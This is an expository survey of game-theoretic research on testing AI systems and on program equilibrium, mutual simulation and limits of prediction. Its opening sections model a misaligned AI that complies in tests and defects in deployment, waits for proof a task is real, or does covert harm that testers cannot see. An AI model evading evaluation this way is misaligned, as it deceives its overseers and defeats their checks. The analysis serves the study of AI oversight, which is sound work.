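Tests easily catch an AI that hates complying, but it is hard to make such an AI comply. Tests don't catch an AI that gains a little from complying, but it has no reason to defect either. If its gain, u, is at least 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of tests, it complies every time, in tests and in reality. At u = 0.1, nine tests are enough. The tester still doesn't know what the AI wants, but this does no harm as long as the model holds.

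Chen and colleagues concentrate on the hostile kind. Their misaligned AI gets R for defecting in deployment, −1 for complying and 0 if the tester rejects it. This is the same as setting u to −1/R, and the formula becomes:

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

However many tests it faces, this AI never complies more than R/(R + 1) of the time, because complying more often would make it lose more from deployment than it gained. With R = 9, the limit is 90%. An AI that defects at least one time in ten has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing 100 tests. Chen and colleagues proved that screening improves with every added test and approaches perfection as the number of tests grows.

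Chen and colleagues chose this kind of AI as a worst case, but they also assume that a rejected AI gets a payoff of 0. An AI that expects the tester to train a replacement with similar aims loses less by being rejected, and they acknowledge that it may then be less disciplined.

### Strict and lenient testers

A tester who rejects an AI after a single defection may give up something useful. Suppose R is 9, half of all AIs are misaligned, and the tester gains 1 when a deployed AI complies and loses 1 when it defects. Aligned AIs always comply.

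- If the tester deploys every AI untested, it averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.
- If it runs many tests and rejects any AI that ever defects, it deploys almost none but the aligned ones and averages about 0.5.
- If it runs many tests and accepts any AI that complies in slightly under 90% of them, a misaligned AI complies just often enough to pass. The tester then gains about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from each misaligned AI and averages about 0.9 overall.

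The lenient policy works because the misaligned AI values deployment enough to comply 90% of the time, and an AI that complies that often is worth deploying. If a defection did 20 times as much harm as a good action did good, the tester would lose on average by deploying such an AI and should be strict instead.

Leniency also requires the tester to keep to its policy. A tester who knows that even a misaligned AI complies 90% of the time will want to deploy the AI whatever the tests show. An AI that foresees this has no reason to comply. Chen and colleagues proved that a tester who can't commit never averages more than it would by rejecting every misaligned AI, which is 0.5 in this example.

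The equilibrium without commitment needs only two tests here. The misaligned AI complies exactly half the time, which leaves the tester indifferent about deploying it. The tester deploys an AI that passes both tests and rejects one that fails the first. If an AI fails only the second test, the payoffs imply that the tester deploys it 60% of the time. At any other rate, the misaligned AI would no longer want to comply exactly half the time.

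### Why the AI has to forget

The tester could try to create the same uncertainty without touching the AI's memory, by keeping the number of tests secret. Suppose the tester randomly draws a number from 0 to 99, runs that many tests and then deploys the AI if it has always complied. The AI remembers every earlier task but doesn't know whether the next one is real. Chen and colleagues show that, with the hostile payoffs, the AI's best plan is to defect on the first task. The tester then catches it in a test 99 times out of 100.

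This works only if the tester always follows the result of the draw. One time in a hundred, the tester has to deploy an AI it has never tested, and if that AI is misaligned, the AI will certainly defect. A tester that thinks this is too risky will run a test instead.

An AI that has complied in 99 tests knows that the next task is real, so it defects. A tester who foresees this won't deploy it at that point, so the task before becomes the last one that could be real, and the AI would defect there instead. The same reasoning applies to each earlier task. Chen and colleagues proved that a tester who can't make commitments and faces an AI that remembers can do no better than decide without any tests.

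An AI that forgets never knows it has reached the last task, so it doesn't start this reasoning. The tester can make the AI forget by running fresh copies or by resetting it after each test. Chen and colleagues add that repeatedly simulating an AI with altered memories might be unethical if such systems can be harmed.

### Testing games as a benchmark

When a game has several kinds of task and many rounds, the best plan is too complicated to work out by hand. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tests algorithms that search for it. In its simplest testing game, a misaligned agent gets 10 for bad behaviour in deployment and 1 for good behaviour. The simulator runs a test with probability 4/5, up to two tests.

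If the simulator makes a fresh draw before each test, an agent that behaves well with probability g can expect:

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g)

The first bracket is the chance of deployment, which can come after no tests, one test or two. The product is highest when g is about 0.55, so the agent misbehaves about 45% of the time. It reaches deployment 48% of the time, and its average payoff is 2.43, compared with 2 if it always misbehaved and 1 if it never did. If two tests were certain, it would misbehave only 26% of the time, so the chance of skipping the tests makes it misbehave more often.

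The benchmark also includes games where the simulator tests several scenarios, as a carmaker might test a self-driving car in the city, on the motorway and in bad weather. An agent may then behave perfectly in one scenario to preserve its chance to misbehave in another. Suppose there is one test, and the test and the real task are each equally likely to be scenario A or scenario B. Misbehaving in the real task is worth 10 in A and 2 in B, and behaving well is worth nothing. The agent's best plan is to misbehave every time in A and never in B. It misbehaves half the time overall, as it would with a single scenario, but only in the scenario where it gains most.

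Twenty of the full benchmark's 61 problems are testing games, which have between 245 and about 4 million positions. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, solved only eight of the 20 within four hours. The largest game it solved had about 66,000 positions.

The other seven algorithms improve a plan step by step until no small change helps, which can leave them stuck with a poor one. This didn't seem to happen in the testing games. All seven reached the same payoff in each game, and it matched the best possible payoff wherever Gurobi found it. The quickest were usually forms of regret matching, a method that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far. One of them took 4 seconds on the game with 66,000 positions, while Gurobi took an hour and a half. It solved the largest game in 7 minutes, while ordinary gradient descent took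 45.

These agents are calculated plans, not trained AI systems. The results show that researchers can work out how an ideal agent would respond to fairly complicated tests, but they aren't evidence that real systems respond the same way.

### What happens if the AI gets a clue

The main objection to the argument is that it assumes the AI can't tell a test from reality. The model shows how much the conclusion depends on this assumption, but not whether testers can make it hold in practice.

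Chen and colleagues proved that a long enough series of tests will almost always catch the hostile AI even if it has unreliable clues about whether it is being tested, provided that every clue it might see in reality has at least some minimum chance of appearing in each test. To make deployment worthwhile for itself, the AI must defect reasonably often after at least one kind of clue. In a long series, it will see that clue many times and eventually defect during a test.

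A clue that appears only in reality is much more dangerous. Suppose the hostile AI has R = 9 and 20% of real tasks contain proof that they are real, while tests never contain proof either way. The AI can defect whenever it has proof and comply otherwise. It then earns 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 per real task on average and passes every test.

With a single test, the AI defects 44% of the time when it has no proof that a task is real, so the test catches it 44% of the time. With eight or more tests, its best plan is to wait for proof before defecting, and the tests never catch it. Adding tests reduces its misbehaviour in deployment from 55% of tasks to 20%, but also removes any chance of finding out that the AI is misaligned. Waiting benefits this AI whenever more than 10% of real tasks can be recognised as real.

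If the AI can instead recognise some tests, it behaves well in those and takes the absence of proof that it is being tested as a sign that the task may be real. Suppose it can recognise half of all tests but can never recognise a real task. With one test, the AI defects whenever it sees no proof, so the test catches it half the time. Ten tests catch it about 77% of the time. Whether more tests help therefore depends on whether the clues identify tests or real tasks.

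### Harm that the tester can't see

Tests can also fail when the AI does not recognise that it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", in which a misaligned AI pursues its aims as far as it can without any risk of detection. For example, a coding assistant might leave a weakness that no reviewer would notice. Pretending looks the same as complying to the tester, so a misaligned AI never simply complies.

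The earlier formula still applies, with the payoff from pretending in place of u. If that payoff is 0.3, the AI openly defects 29% of the time when there is one test. With three or more tests, it never openly defects, so it passes them all, and the only effect of testing is that it does its damage covertly.

Kovařík and colleagues give this case and the case of conclusive clues as reasons not to overinterpret their formula. Someone who looked only at the basic model might conclude that enough tests could reduce the harm from a misaligned AI to almost nothing. They offer their models as illustrations, and argue that stating the assumptions openly makes the unrealistic ones easier to see.

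Chen and colleagues answer the objection by limiting where their scheme applies. The tester must be able to simulate the task convincingly and judge whether the AI did it well, and the AI must care about the result only when the task is real. A proof of a mathematical conjecture is easy to check. Long projects that involve planning are harder to check and to simulate, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable tasks may often be of this kind.

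Some critics go further and say that tests will stop working for AI systems far more capable than people, so research on better tests creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues agree that a more capable AI might notice more clues about where it is, but they consider the evidence that testing must eventually fail "far from conclusive", though the first author, Vojtěch Kovařík, is sympathetic to the critics' view.

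## The case that mutual simulation makes cooperation possible

In the testing games, only the tester could simulate the other side, so only the AI had to consider that it might be in a simulation. If each player can simulate the other, both have to consider this, which may lead both to cooperate. The usual test case is the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose each player can either take $1 for itself or give the other player $3. Taking the dollar counts as defecting, and giving counts as cooperating. The first player's payoff comes first:

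| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the other player's program and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

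When both players submit the exact-copy program of McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz, the result is a program equilibrium in this game, because a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1 instead of 3.

But players who write their programs separately are unlikely to write identical ones. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who studies these games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan that one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament where programs searched each other's code for particular words, and he thought the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

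When exact copies do meet, they can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a theorem about such programs, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses as its benchmark. The theorem covers every outcome that the players can bring about by choosing independently, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. Game theorists call a result of this kind a folk theorem.

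Some of these outcomes are lopsided. One player might cooperate every time and the other only 60% of the time, which gives them average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4. The first player accepts this because the second player's program will defect against any program other than the agreed one.

### Simulating the other program and copying its move

A program could instead judge its opponent by what it does. The obvious way is to run the opponent's program and copy its choice. This works if only one player does it, because the other player then gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 by submitting one that defects. But if both players submit a copying program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision.

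Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks this loop with a program that occasionally cooperates without looking. He calls it the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε (epsilon) is a small probability:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent(FairBot) and copy its action
```

When two FairBots with ε = 0.1 meet, each has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates the other, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating at once, and so on. Each real program sets off nine simulations on average, and has about a 0.5% chance of needing 50 or more. Eventually some program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation. The program simulating it then cooperates too, as does every program further up the chain, so the two real programs always cooperate.

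Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates only when it doesn't look. The defector's average payoff is:

4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε

A player who cooperates with FairBot gets 3, so defecting is no better as long as 1 + 3ε ≤ 3, or ε ≤ 2/3.

| ε | Average payoff from always defecting against FairBot | Simulations each FairBot needs against another, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 99 |
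| 0.1 | 1.30 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 3.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.40 | 0.25 |

Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. If a program cooperates one percentage point more often, its owner gives up 1 cent on average. In return, FairBot cooperates 1 − ε percentage points more often, and each of those points is worth 3 cents. Cooperating is worthwhile when 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, which again means ε is at most 2/3.

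A program receives FairBot's source code as its input both in the simulation and in the real game. It therefore cannot cooperate only when FairBot is simulating it, unless something else reveals the simulation.

Oesterheld compares FairBot to tit for tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. FairBot does the same within a single game, using simulations in place of earlier rounds.

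FairBot responds only to its opponent's behaviour, so extra spaces in the opponent's code make no difference. It can also handle an opponent whose code nobody can interpret, such as a large neural network. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot cooperates with several programs that look for mathematical proofs about their opponents, but not with the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

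### What FairBot costs its owner

Filan thought it wasteful for two FairBots to simulate each other for so long when the result is certain. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, might detect the pattern. It could then draw the number of simulations at random without running them all.

Filan also objected that FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 3 when it could have had 4. Oesterheld replied that exploiting such a program may be risky, because its owner might have picked it at random from a series of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program facing the first may be in a simulation that the second is running. If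 it defects there, it loses the second program's cooperation in the real game.

So far there is little evidence about which programs players would submit. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had large language models write programs for games of this kind. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, but others maximised the player's own payoff or were deceptive.

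### Three or more players

With three players, FairBot would have to simulate both of the others, and each of those copies would also have to simulate two players. The simulations can then multiply faster than they finish. If h is the chance that a program ever finishes, then:

h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

A program finishes if it cooperates at once, which happens with probability ε, or if both of its simulations finish. For ε below 1/2, the probability that it ever finishes is h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, this is only one in nine.

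Sometimes a program needs to simulate only one of the other players, chosen at random. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that sees a defection can defect too, which punishes everybody, so it doesn't need to know who started it. Cooper and colleagues show that this fails in games where the punishment has to fall on the right player. In their example, two of the players can each give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves. The third player can punish one of these two by taking 3 from it and giving that to the other. If the punisher simulates one player and sees it defect, that player may only have been reacting to a defection it saw in its own simulation.

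To solve both problems, Cooper and colleagues have each program decide in advance how deep its simulations will go. All the programs receive the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below a threshold ε. If ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.88, 0.04, the count is 3.

1. It runs every player's program on the list that starts at 0.04. The count there is zero, so programs of this design act at once.
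2. It runs them all again on the list that starts at 0.88. The count is now one, so they first simulate the round above and then respond to it.
3. It runs them on the list that starts at 0.35, where the count is two.
4. It looks at all three rounds and chooses its own action.

Each simulation has a lower count than the program that runs it, so the process has to end. The program can also read the rounds in order and identify who defected first. A simulated program has the number of rounds before its own but not the number that will follow, so it can't detect that it is in a simulation.

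The program has to store its results. With three players and a count of nine, it needs only 27 different simulations, but without stored results it would repeat them every time one program called another and run 262,143.

Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for these programs. With any number of players, the programs can sustain every outcome in which each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Shared randomness also allows outcomes that the players couldn't reach by choosing independently.

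A player might try to escape detection by having its program use private random numbers, which the simulations can't reproduce. The other players see only that the program used private numbers, not what it does in simulation, but they can punish it for using them.

### Cheating at random

Without a shared list of random numbers, an opponent that expects simulation can sometimes profit by cheating at random. In a two-player example from Cooper and colleagues, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second player. If the first player sends the money, it doubles to $6, and the second player can return $4 or keep everything.

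Suppose the first player simulates the second player once and sends the money if the copy returns $4. A second player that always returns the $4 earns $2. But if it keeps everything with probability q, using private randomness, its average payoff is:

(1 − q) × (2(1 − q) + 6q) = (1 − q)(2 + 4q)

At q = 1/4, this comes to $2.25, so the second player earns more by cheating occasionally than by never cheating. The first player can fix this by simulating twice and sending the money only if both copies return the $4. The first bracket then becomes (1 − q)², the payoff at q = 1/4 falls to about $1.69, and the second player does best by never cheating.

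With three players, even repeated simulation may not be enough for cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing, unless both of the others have hired a lawyer, in which case all three get 9. Lawyers are therefore a good deterrent only if both of the others hire one.

Suppose the first pirate defects three quarters of the time, and arranges its private randomness so that any one program's simulations show it either defecting in every round or in none. Each of the other pirates then sees the defection with probability 3/4. Since their random numbers are independent, both see it only 9/16 of the time, whether or not the first pirate really defects. If they respond by hiring lawyers, the first pirate's average payoffs are:

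when it defects: 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 14 ≈ 11.19

when it cooperates: 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 10 ≈ 9.44

overall: 3/4 × 11.19 + 1/4 × 9.44 ≈ 10.75

This is more than the 10 it would get by always cooperating. If the others punish it by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues proved, under a mild condition about programs finishing, that without shared randomness, no programs that judge each other only by simulation can secure full cooperation among the pirates. With shared randomness, the other two notice a defection together, and cooperation becomes possible.

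The Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this difficulty because each player's choice adds a separate amount to the payoffs, either 1 for itself or 3 for the other player. Cooper and colleagues proved that the folk theorem holds in games with this property even if all the randomness is private. The game where one player must punish the right defector also has this property.

### A simulation that both players watch

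In the program games so far, each program runs its own simulations. In a 2024 paper on recursive joint simulation, Kovarik and colleagues consider a device that simulates both agents playing the game and shows both of them the result. The agents need to see only each other's behaviour, not each other's code. As in most of the models so far, payoffs depend only on what the real agents do.

Running one such simulation of the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't produce cooperation, just as playing the game twice doesn't when only the second round counts. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch, so agents who do see one know that they are real. Nobody will react to what they do next, so each defects whatever the simulation showed. The simulated agents have no reason to cooperate either, because cooperating earns them no reward.

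Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents the device as well. Each time someone tries to use it, it runs a simulation with probability p and refuses with probability 1 − p, so the simulations eventually stop. For agents A and B:

```
play(A, B):
    with probability p:
        seen = play(A, B)
    otherwise:
        seen = empty list
    each agent looks at seen and chooses an action
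    return seen with the two new actions added at the end
```

Suppose the device runs a simulation, runs another inside it, and then refuses:

1. The innermost agents see an empty list and choose their actions.
2. The agents one level up see the actions from that round and choose theirs.
3. The real agents see both earlier rounds and choose. Only these last actions determine the payoffs.

The agents in the second round see exactly what real agents would see if the device had run only one simulation. However long the list is, an agent has a 1 − p chance of being real and a p chance of having other agents above it who will see what it does. Most rules for assigning probabilities to one's own location give these figures.

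### Why nested simulation works like repeated play

The innermost round comes first, and each round leads to another with probability p. The chance that round k takes place is p^(k−1), and the chance that it is the real one is:

p^(k−1) × (1 − p)

An agent's average payoff is therefore the sum, over all rounds, of this probability times the payoff from that round's actions.

Agents could instead play the game repeatedly, with real payoffs in every round, and value each round p times as much as the one before. If the weights of all the rounds add up to 1, round k has weight p^(k−1) × (1 − p). With p = 0.9, the first three rounds have weights of 10%, 9% and 8.1%, which are also the chances that each is the real round under nested simulation.

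The two formulas are the same, so every pair of strategies earns the same average payoffs in both games. The infinitely repeated game and the game with nested simulation therefore have the same equilibria. Kovarik and colleagues prove this for any number of players, so the existing folk theorem for repeated games also applies to nested simulation.

One strategy that produces cooperation is grim trigger, which cooperates as long as the list shows no defection and otherwise defects. Suppose both agents use it and one of them considers defecting after seeing only cooperation. If it is real, it gets 4. If it is in a simulation, every agent above it sees the defection and defects, so the real agents get 1. Its average payoff is:

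4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

Cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields an expected 4 − 3p, so defecting is no better if p is at least 1/3. If the device refuses only 1% of the time, a defector expects 1.03. Agents also have a reason to carry out the punishment, because once the list shows that the other agent will defect, defecting too yields 1 instead of 0.

FairBot needs ε to be at most 2/3, which is the same condition with ε in place of 1 − p. In both cases, a defector gets 1 if its defection has been seen and 4 otherwise.

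In this argument, an agent cooperates because the other agent may see what it does, so Kovarik and colleagues argue that their result doesn't depend on any controversial view about how to make decisions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the name superrationality for a different idea, that similar agents should cooperate because they will probably make the same choice. That idea depends on a disputed answer to Newcomb's problem.

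### When everyone knows where the simulations stop

In practice, simulations take time and money, so there may be a fixed limit on how many the device can run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a known limit prevents cooperation, much as it made the tests fail for an AI that remembered them. Agents who see the maximum number of rounds know that they are real, so they defect, and the defection spreads back to the innermost round.

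The agents need to remain uncertain about where the simulations will stop, so making the device run more reliably up to a known limit doesn't help. If it always runs exactly three simulations, only the fourth round can be real, and the game is the same as if the device didn't exist. Kovarik and colleagues suggest a device that runs only when a human operator pulls a lever, since the operator will lose patience at some unknown point. In some other games, cooperation can survive a known limit, as it can when people play those games a fixed number of times.

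### Extortion and consent

The folk theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by cooperating with an opponent who will defect whatever it sees. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection also remains a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, though no longer the only one.

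Grim trigger can also enforce unfair terms. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one agent defects whenever the number of simulations it has seen is divisible by 10, while the other must always cooperate. If the victim ever refuses to cooperate, the extorting agent defects from then on. If the simulation device has a 1% chance of refusing to run a simulation, the extorting agent's average payoff is about 3.1 and the victim's is about 2.7.

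Much harsher terms are possible. For example, the extorting agent could defect in three rounds out of every five while requiring the victim to cooperate in all of them. The extorting agent would then average about 3.6 per round and the victim about 1.2. The victim still does better by complying, because rebelling would earn it only about 1.

Kovarik and colleagues accept that the device could in theory make things worse than the ordinary game, but they don't expect this to happen often. The device can't be used on a player who hasn't agreed to it, because each player must hand its decision to an agent that the device can simulate. The players also need a third party they all trust to run the device, or possibly cryptographic tools to run it together. Kovarik and colleagues therefore expect players to take part only if each thinks it will do better with the device than without it.

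This is a good reply to the worry that simulation will leave someone worse off, provided the players can refuse and correctly foresee which equilibrium they will reach. It is a weaker reply to the worry about extortion. Without the device, both players would defect and get 1, so even a player who expects only 1.2 has a reason to agree. That player could hold out for better terms, but then the two face the same bargaining problem as in the number-demand game, and the device doesn't determine who concedes.

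## Whether two agents can each simulate the other

FairBot and nested simulation reach a decision because their simulations stop at random, so neither player has to run the other's real decision in full. In a stricter kind of mutual simulation, each player would work out exactly what the other will do before choosing. There is a logical objection to this when one player wants to match the other's choice and the second wants to differ, and an objection about time that applies whatever the players want.

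### Matching pennies and the step count

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. The matcher wins if the coins show the same side, and the mismatcher wins if they show different sides. If m is the matcher's choice and d the mismatcher's, and each plays the best response to its prediction, then:

the matcher predicted correctly: m = d

the mismatcher predicted correctly: m ≠ d

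In every round, either the matcher or the mismatcher predicts the other's move correctly, but never both. If the matcher is right 70% of the time, the mismatcher is right 30% of the time, however fast their computers are. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, which disproves the claim that a predictor is perfect by constructing something that does the opposite of whatever it predicts.

Two friends who want to meet at the same café don't have this problem, since both predictions can be right. But they still can't both run each other in full. Suppose A's run includes every step of B's run, plus at least one step to use the result, and B's run includes every step of A's in the same way:

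steps(A) ≥ steps(B) + 1

steps(B) ≥ steps(A) + 1

Together, these require A's run to be at least two steps longer than itself. Similarly, *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) argues that a machine with a time limit can't simulate itself within that limit, whatever kind of computer it is, because simulation always takes some extra work.

### The chooser who wants to be unpredictable

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven uses a diagonal argument to claim that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if physics is deterministic. He imagines a chooser who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option to take. The chooser is rational, can take any of the options, has all the predictor's information, and has time to work out what follows from it.

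If that information implied that the chooser would take option 3, the chooser would work this out and take something else. So the information must either contain a mistake or imply nothing about the choice. Expecting this and reversing the prediction doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser copies the calculation, including any reversals, and then avoids the final answer.

Scriven compares copying the prediction and then avoiding it with choosing at random. With n options, a random choice surprises the predictor with probability (n − 1)/n, while the copying strategy always does. Copying therefore raises the chance of surprise from 50% to 100% when there are two options, but only from 90% to 100% when there are ten. Scriven accepts that a predictor with secret information can succeed, and advises such a predictor to save the information for when a lot is at stake, since using it may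 reveal it.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson (1966) point out a hidden assumption in Scriven's argument. The predictor has to take account of the chooser's calculation, while the chooser has to copy the predictor's, so the more one of them calculates, the more the other needs to. Scriven assumes that both can have enough computing power at once. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

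Suppose, for illustration, that each needs 100 steps more than the other has available:

| Predictor's steps | Chooser's steps | Who finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,000 | The predictor | The prediction is correct |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | The chooser | The predictor can only guess |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither | Both can only guess |

For any chooser, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to simulate it, and for any predictor, there could be a chooser with enough to do the same. It doesn't follow that one chooser could defeat every predictor, just as every number has a larger one but there is no largest number.

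Scriven could instead imagine a chooser who keeps calculating for as long as necessary. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then do the same. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

When two players have unequal computing power, the one with more can predict the other exactly, but not the reverse. The player with less power may still do well by committing first, but not in matching pennies.

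### Players who learn from each other's moves

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to say what perfectly rational players would do. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), Binmore counted at least ten definitions of equilibrium with a serious claim to be the right one for games where moves reveal information. In the second part (1988), he explored what it would mean to model rational players as computing machines.

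Greater computing power doesn't make such players fully able to respond to each other. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame first consider players that are finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Every automaton's strategy has a best response that another automaton could play, but there may be no automaton that can find it. They conclude that this problem remains when the players are Turing machines, the standard model of a general-purpose computer.

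A player might settle for predicting the probabilities of the opponent's moves. In matching pennies for $1, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin, and each can correctly predict that the other will. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that such predictions can fail if the players don't know each other's payoffs.

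In their example, the players bet snacks and drinks instead of dollars. They play once a day, and each knows only their own tastes. Suppose the mismatcher values the chips she wins with heads at 1.1 and the coke she wins with tails at 1, and loses 1 whenever the coins match. If she thinks the matcher will play heads with probability p, her expected payoffs are:

heads: 1.1(1 − p) − p = 1.1 − 2.1p

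tails: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

These are equal only if p is 2.1/4.1, or about 51.2%. At any other forecast, a perfectly rational mismatcher plays the better side and doesn't randomise. Her forecast depends only on the moves so far, so she has finitely many possible forecasts. Her payoffs could be anything within a continuous range, so the chance that one of those forecasts makes her exactly indifferent is zero.

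The same goes for the matcher, so both players choose a definite side each day. If both were good predictors, each would foresee the other's choice, which is impossible in matching pennies. Foster and Young proved that even when players plan ahead, at least one of them never learns to predict the other, with probability 1, whatever rule they use to learn from past moves. According to the published abstract, the forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

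This theorem assumes that the players learn only by watching each other's actions. A player who could read the other's program might find that player's payoffs there and calculate the equilibrium probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't limit what a player can learn by simulating an opponent.

### Devices that answer questions about each other

The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit that doesn't depend on computing time. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an inference device as anything with a setting and a yes-or-no answer, such as a computer together with the scientist who programs it. The device infers a fact about the world if, for every possible value of that fact, it has a setting that guarantees a correct answer to "is this the value?"

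Suppose devices A and B can infer each other's answers. A must have a setting for the question "does B answer yes?", in which its answer always matches B's. It must also have a setting for "does B answer no?", in which its answer is always the opposite of B's. B needs two such settings as well. Now put A on "always the same" and B on "always the opposite":

A's answer = B's answer

B's answer ≠ A's answer

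Two agents trying to simulate each other face the same problem as the players in matching pennies. By Wolpert's theorem, at most one of two devices can infer the other if every setting of one can occur together with every setting of the other. This limit would hold even for devices more powerful than any computer. It also applies to answers that arrive after the event, so it covers observation and memory as well as prediction.

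The theorem allows an exception for devices whose settings depend on each other. Suppose a single switch controls both devices. In one position they always give the same answer, and in the other they always give opposite answers. Each device then infers the other, because the contradictory combination never occurs. But players in a game can normally choose their settings independently, and here they can't.

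Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can reproduce the other's answer for every setting the other might have. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if a switch connects them.

### Reasoning about code without running it

Players can avoid the step-count problem by reasoning about each other's programs. Nobody has to run a program that adds 2 a million times to know that it will output an even number. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) uses the logic of mathematical proof to apply this idea to program equilibrium.

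Their approach uses a program, also called FairBot, that runs no simulations. It cooperates if it can prove, within a fixed system of logic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. It isn't obvious what happens when two such programs meet, because each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows why they cooperate. Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself":

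1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
2. The system can verify this from FairBot's code, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", it also proves the sentence itself.
4. The system therefore proves P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

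The same reasoning can't prove mutual defection, because FairBot defects only when there is no proof of cooperation. To show that a proof of defection would lead to defection, the system would have to rule out a proof of cooperation as well, and so prove that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that.

If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. If both players submit FairBot, neither can gain by switching to another program, as with the exact-copy program.

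The ideal FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs before concluding that none exists. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends the approach to agents with limited resources. Unlike the simulating FairBot, a proof-based FairBot also defects against any program whose cooperation it can't prove, even if that program would cooperate. Such programs could include large neural networks.

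Proofs don't remove the logical objection either. Suppose the matcher plays heads if it can prove that the mismatcher will play heads, and otherwise plays tails. The mismatcher plays tails if it can prove that the matcher will play heads, and otherwise plays heads. If the proof system proves only true statements, neither program finds a proof. The matcher plays tails and the mismatcher plays heads, so the mismatcher wins.

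But the mismatcher wins only because of the moves the programs default to when they find no proof. If the mismatcher instead played heads only after proving that the matcher would play tails, both would play tails and the matcher would win.

### Oracles that randomise

Another solution is to predict probabilities and let the predictor randomise. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A typical question is "will this program output 1 with a probability above 50%?" The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below 50%, but may answer at random if it is exactly 50%.

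Suppose a program asks this question about itself and does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Always saying yes would be wrong, because the program would never output 1, and always saying no would be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 50%, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

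In matching pennies, each player can ask whether the other will play heads with a probability above 50%. The matcher plays heads after a yes, and the mismatcher plays tails after a yes. The probabilities are consistent in only one case:

- If the matcher favoured heads, the oracle would tell the mismatcher so, and the mismatcher would always play tails. The oracle would then tell the matcher no, and the matcher would always play tails.
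- If the matcher favoured tails, the mismatcher would always play heads, and so would the matcher.
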